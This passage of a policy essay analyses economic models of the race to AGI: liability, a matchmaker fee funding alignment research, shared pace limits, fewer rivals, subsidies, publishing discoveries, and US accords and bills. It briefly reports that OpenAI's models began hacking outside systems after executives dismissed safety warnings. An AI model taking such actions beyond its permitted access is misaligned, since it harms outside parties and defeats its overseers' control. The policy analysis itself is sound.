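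Ordinary lawsuits also deter too little when an accident could do more damage than the developer can pay for. A developer worth $500 billion that risks a $5 trillion accident can lose only a tenth of what the accident would cost, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Penalties smaller than the full damage still discourage some deployments. They are least likely to deter a country that expects to lose its sovereignty if it comes second, and no court could make such a country pay.

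*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to avoid the need for a court. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their decisions do to others. In Kapelko's voluntary version, a matchmaker finds AI labs that would gain from sharing computers, data or discoveries, and charges them a fee for arranging it. The fee should equal the expected damage from their cooperation making AGI arrive sooner. The matchmaker spends the fee on alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

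Suppose a deal would raise two labs' combined value by $10 billion, and arranging it themselves would cost $4 billion in negotiations and checks. If a matchmaker charges $3 billion, they use it. But if the deal raises the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, the right fee is the expected harm, $5 billion, and the labs do better arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko assumes that the fee would usually be far below the gains, which becomes harder to believe as the possible disaster gets worse.

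Labs that met through the matchmaker could also deal directly the next time. Kapelko would exclude labs that did this from future deals, which is a serious threat in an industry with few possible partners.

A more basic problem is that alignment research can also make AI more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded work does this, the scheme will fail however many deals are arranged. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects that score low on a measure of general ability, but acknowledges that these would be difficult to identify.

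Even then, the labs' incentives change only once AGI is almost perfectly safe. With a disaster loss of 50, a deployment cost of 1 and a runner-up that gets a tenth of the value, labs stop deploying at an expected loss only once AGI has a 99.75 percent chance of working. If the runner-up gets nothing, they stop only if AGI is certain to work. The matchmaker looks more useful as a way to pay for safety research than as a way to end the race.

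### One pace for everyone

Gan compares one of three labs limiting its capability research with all three following the same limit. Without a limit, each lab uses half its computing for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' research if one lab follows it | Chance of catastrophe if one lab follows it | Chance if all three follow it |
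|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of computing | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that almost stops its capability research on its own achieves only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to the whole industry, because rivals' systems can still destroy the lab.

The rivals in the table slow down a little, probably because each has a better chance of winning once a competitor falls back, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But if one of three equal labs slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize is more than three times what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With five labs, the threshold rises from three times to 15 times.

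Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company's example. In their model, competitors should slow down if a company convincingly commits to a safer pace, and all of them can end up better off, according to an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Rivals have to believe the commitment, and although they can see Anthropic's six-week delay, Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

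A joint pledge to slow down has a similar problem, because each lab would gain by breaking it while the others kept it. Gan's common rule therefore needs someone to enforce it. Companies may welcome enforcement. Bueno de Mesquita argues that they can call for regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to keep up.

How well a rule holds depends on how quickly inspectors catch a company that breaks it. Suppose three evenly matched labs compete for a $1.5 trillion prize. A lab that secretly got a year ahead would raise its chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent, a gain worth about $330 billion. If inspectors caught it after a month, the gain would be about $25 billion. A large AI company could pay a fine of that size, so fast detection also makes penalties more realistic.

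Inspectors could monitor AI chips, audit safety work and study how models reach their answers. In Tan's model, a leader that knows its rival is far from AGI can stop worrying about the race and wait until it expects a profit.

The same knowledge becomes dangerous near the end of the race, because a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unfinished system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, so that countries fear second place less. Fudenberg and Koh also find that somewhat faster news can break up an informal truce, so more monitoring may not always help.

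### Fewer rivals

With two labs instead of three, the race in Gan's model takes almost 28 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent. With four or five labs, the race takes less than 15 months and the chance rises to 81 percent. So a single merger could do nearly as much as a common rule that delayed three labs by up to a year.

Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in March 2026 that the United States was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was pleased that the labs kept overtaking one another on tests, which is close to what Gan's model treats as the danger.

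Customers have good reason to agree with Baasch, because competition keeps prices down. And if one lab absorbed all its rivals and its system then failed, there might be no independent system to help contain it.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competing companies and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. Supporting companies without limiting their number could backfire, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources make AGI safer only when there are few companies.

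A government could also influence the race through the price of computing, for example by subsidising one developer's use of cloud computers. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can use its cheap computing for safety. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely, because the developer still has to compete and may use much of the subsidy to get ahead.

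If better systems are much harder to make safe, Jensen and colleagues usually favour subsidising the more productive developer. This widens its lead and eases the pressure on it, whereas helping the weaker developer catch up would make both cut corners on safety. If safety and performance go together, as they partly do in self-driving cars, helping the weaker developer is the better choice.

Subsidising the most cautious developer reliably reduces the risk of disaster only when that developer is much more cautious than its rivals. If it is only somewhat more cautious, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely. This makes the policy difficult for a government to apply, because the companies it must choose among all present themselves as the responsible one.

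A leader might also persuade a rival to quit the race by sharing some of its technology. According to Jensen and colleagues, Stafford and Trager modelled this kind of deal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and found that the leader can gain from it, but only if the two are not too close in ability. It is therefore more plausible with a small country's AI programme than between OpenAI and Anthropic.

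Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a case for adding a competitor if it is a public project that puts safety before speed. It would offer a safer route to AGI, and private companies might become more careful in response. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. These benefits depend on the project staying cautious. A government that feared losing to China would be tempted to rush its own project, which would then add to the race.

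Competition law complicates joint action between companies. Courts are suspicious when competitors agree to produce less, and an agreement to do less research could look similar. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and shared standards against the harm to competition, and that a rule about research or safety is different from one about prices. But he doesn't claim that this makes an exemption from competition law harmless. Companies that met to discuss safety could also learn a good deal about one another's products and plans. A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than bargaining with each other.

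### Publishing every discovery

Labs in Gan's model also stop racing if they all publish their discoveries immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so hurrying doesn't help anyone win the prize.

Publication also removes the hazard externality, the problem that each of three racing labs counts only a third of the danger it adds. If all three build on the same discoveries, one lab's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward, but only by a third as much as it would have brought forward that lab's own arrival if it hadn't shared the results. The lab's benefit shrinks in proportion to the danger it counts, so it chooses the same amount of research that a common rule would require. Research falls to 0.06 percent of computing without anyone setting a limit.

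In practice, publishing discoveries would fall well short of erasing a lab's lead. A lab that published six months late would keep a six-month head start, which would raise its chance of beating two level rivals from 33 to 44 percent. Labs would also have a strong reason to keep their best ideas private, and it is harder for an inspector to prove that a researcher hid an idea than to count chips.

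Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also see whatever labs published. If American labs published everything and Chinese labs didn't, the Americans would give up their lead and still face a competitor with private research. Criminals could use the discoveries too, but the model covers only catastrophes caused by AI escaping human control.

Today's open models fall well short of Gan's ideal because their developers release finished models rather than sharing each discovery as they make it. This helps followers catch up but doesn't stop the leaders from pulling ahead again.

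### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at length, and the quotations support Gan's reading that it sets no limit on speed. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and a committee of independent directors receives the results. None of these promises concerns how fast a company trains or releases models, and the report mentions no penalty for breaking them.

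The accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, now Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The audits could still make AI safer. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an outside auditor and a committee of directors should have a chance to catch such a problem even if executives ignore it, and they might insist that the company fix it before a release. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so customers and rivals may never learn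 what an auditor found.

Companies might also use part of any safety gain to go faster. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But lower danger makes speed more attractive, so the labs would raise the share of their computing devoted to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 percent. Turning the accord into law would make its audits compulsory, but each company could still choose its own speed.

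Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would make it less profitable to rush a careless product to market. But companies could still race to train better models and use them privately, including for AI research, where a short lead is most likely to grow.

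The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a common rule because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could notice a company secretly speeding up development much sooner than an auditor who visited once a year.

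Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the entire takeoff in Gan's three-lab race, so they could come too late. The draft permits the government to limit the pace but does not require it to, and an administration that regarded speed as a national advantage could decide not to. American limits would also not bind developers in China.

### The case against slowing down

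The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) takes almost the opposite view from Gan. It argues that American companies must be free of red tape for the country to keep its global leadership, and that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". A common rule would put that leadership at risk if rivals not bound by it kept developing AGI. It would also delay whatever good AGI could do.

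About 60 million people die each year. If AGI's medical discoveries prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delaying AGI would mean 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points.

That is a low bar if the danger is close to Gan's figures, but not if it is tiny or if most people would survive the disaster. Tan defends erring on the side of delay because the losses from delay are finite and recoverable, unlike those from global ruin. That may be true for society as a whole, but the loss is not recoverable for a patient who dies a year before the cure arrives.

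Delay also makes AI safer only if safety researchers learn something in the extra time. In Gan's model, if they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only keep dangerous systems in use for more months, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Anyone who thinks researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by building it has a serious reason to doubt the value of a long pause.

Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average, which limits how long the United States could wait on its own. By Gan's figures, slowing all three labs by about four months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent, and slowing them by about ten months would lower it to 52 percent. A seven-month delay would put the chance between 66 and 52 percent. The United States would have used up its lead and still faced a greater than even chance of catastrophe, without counting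 any danger from Chinese labs.

This may underestimate what an American rule could achieve. Chinese developers learn partly from American models and published research, so they would probably slow down too if they had less to copy. But they also have capable researchers of their own, and nobody knows how much they would slow. Gan's common rule adds more than four years to the takeoff, and the United States could hardly wait that long unless China accepted the rule too.
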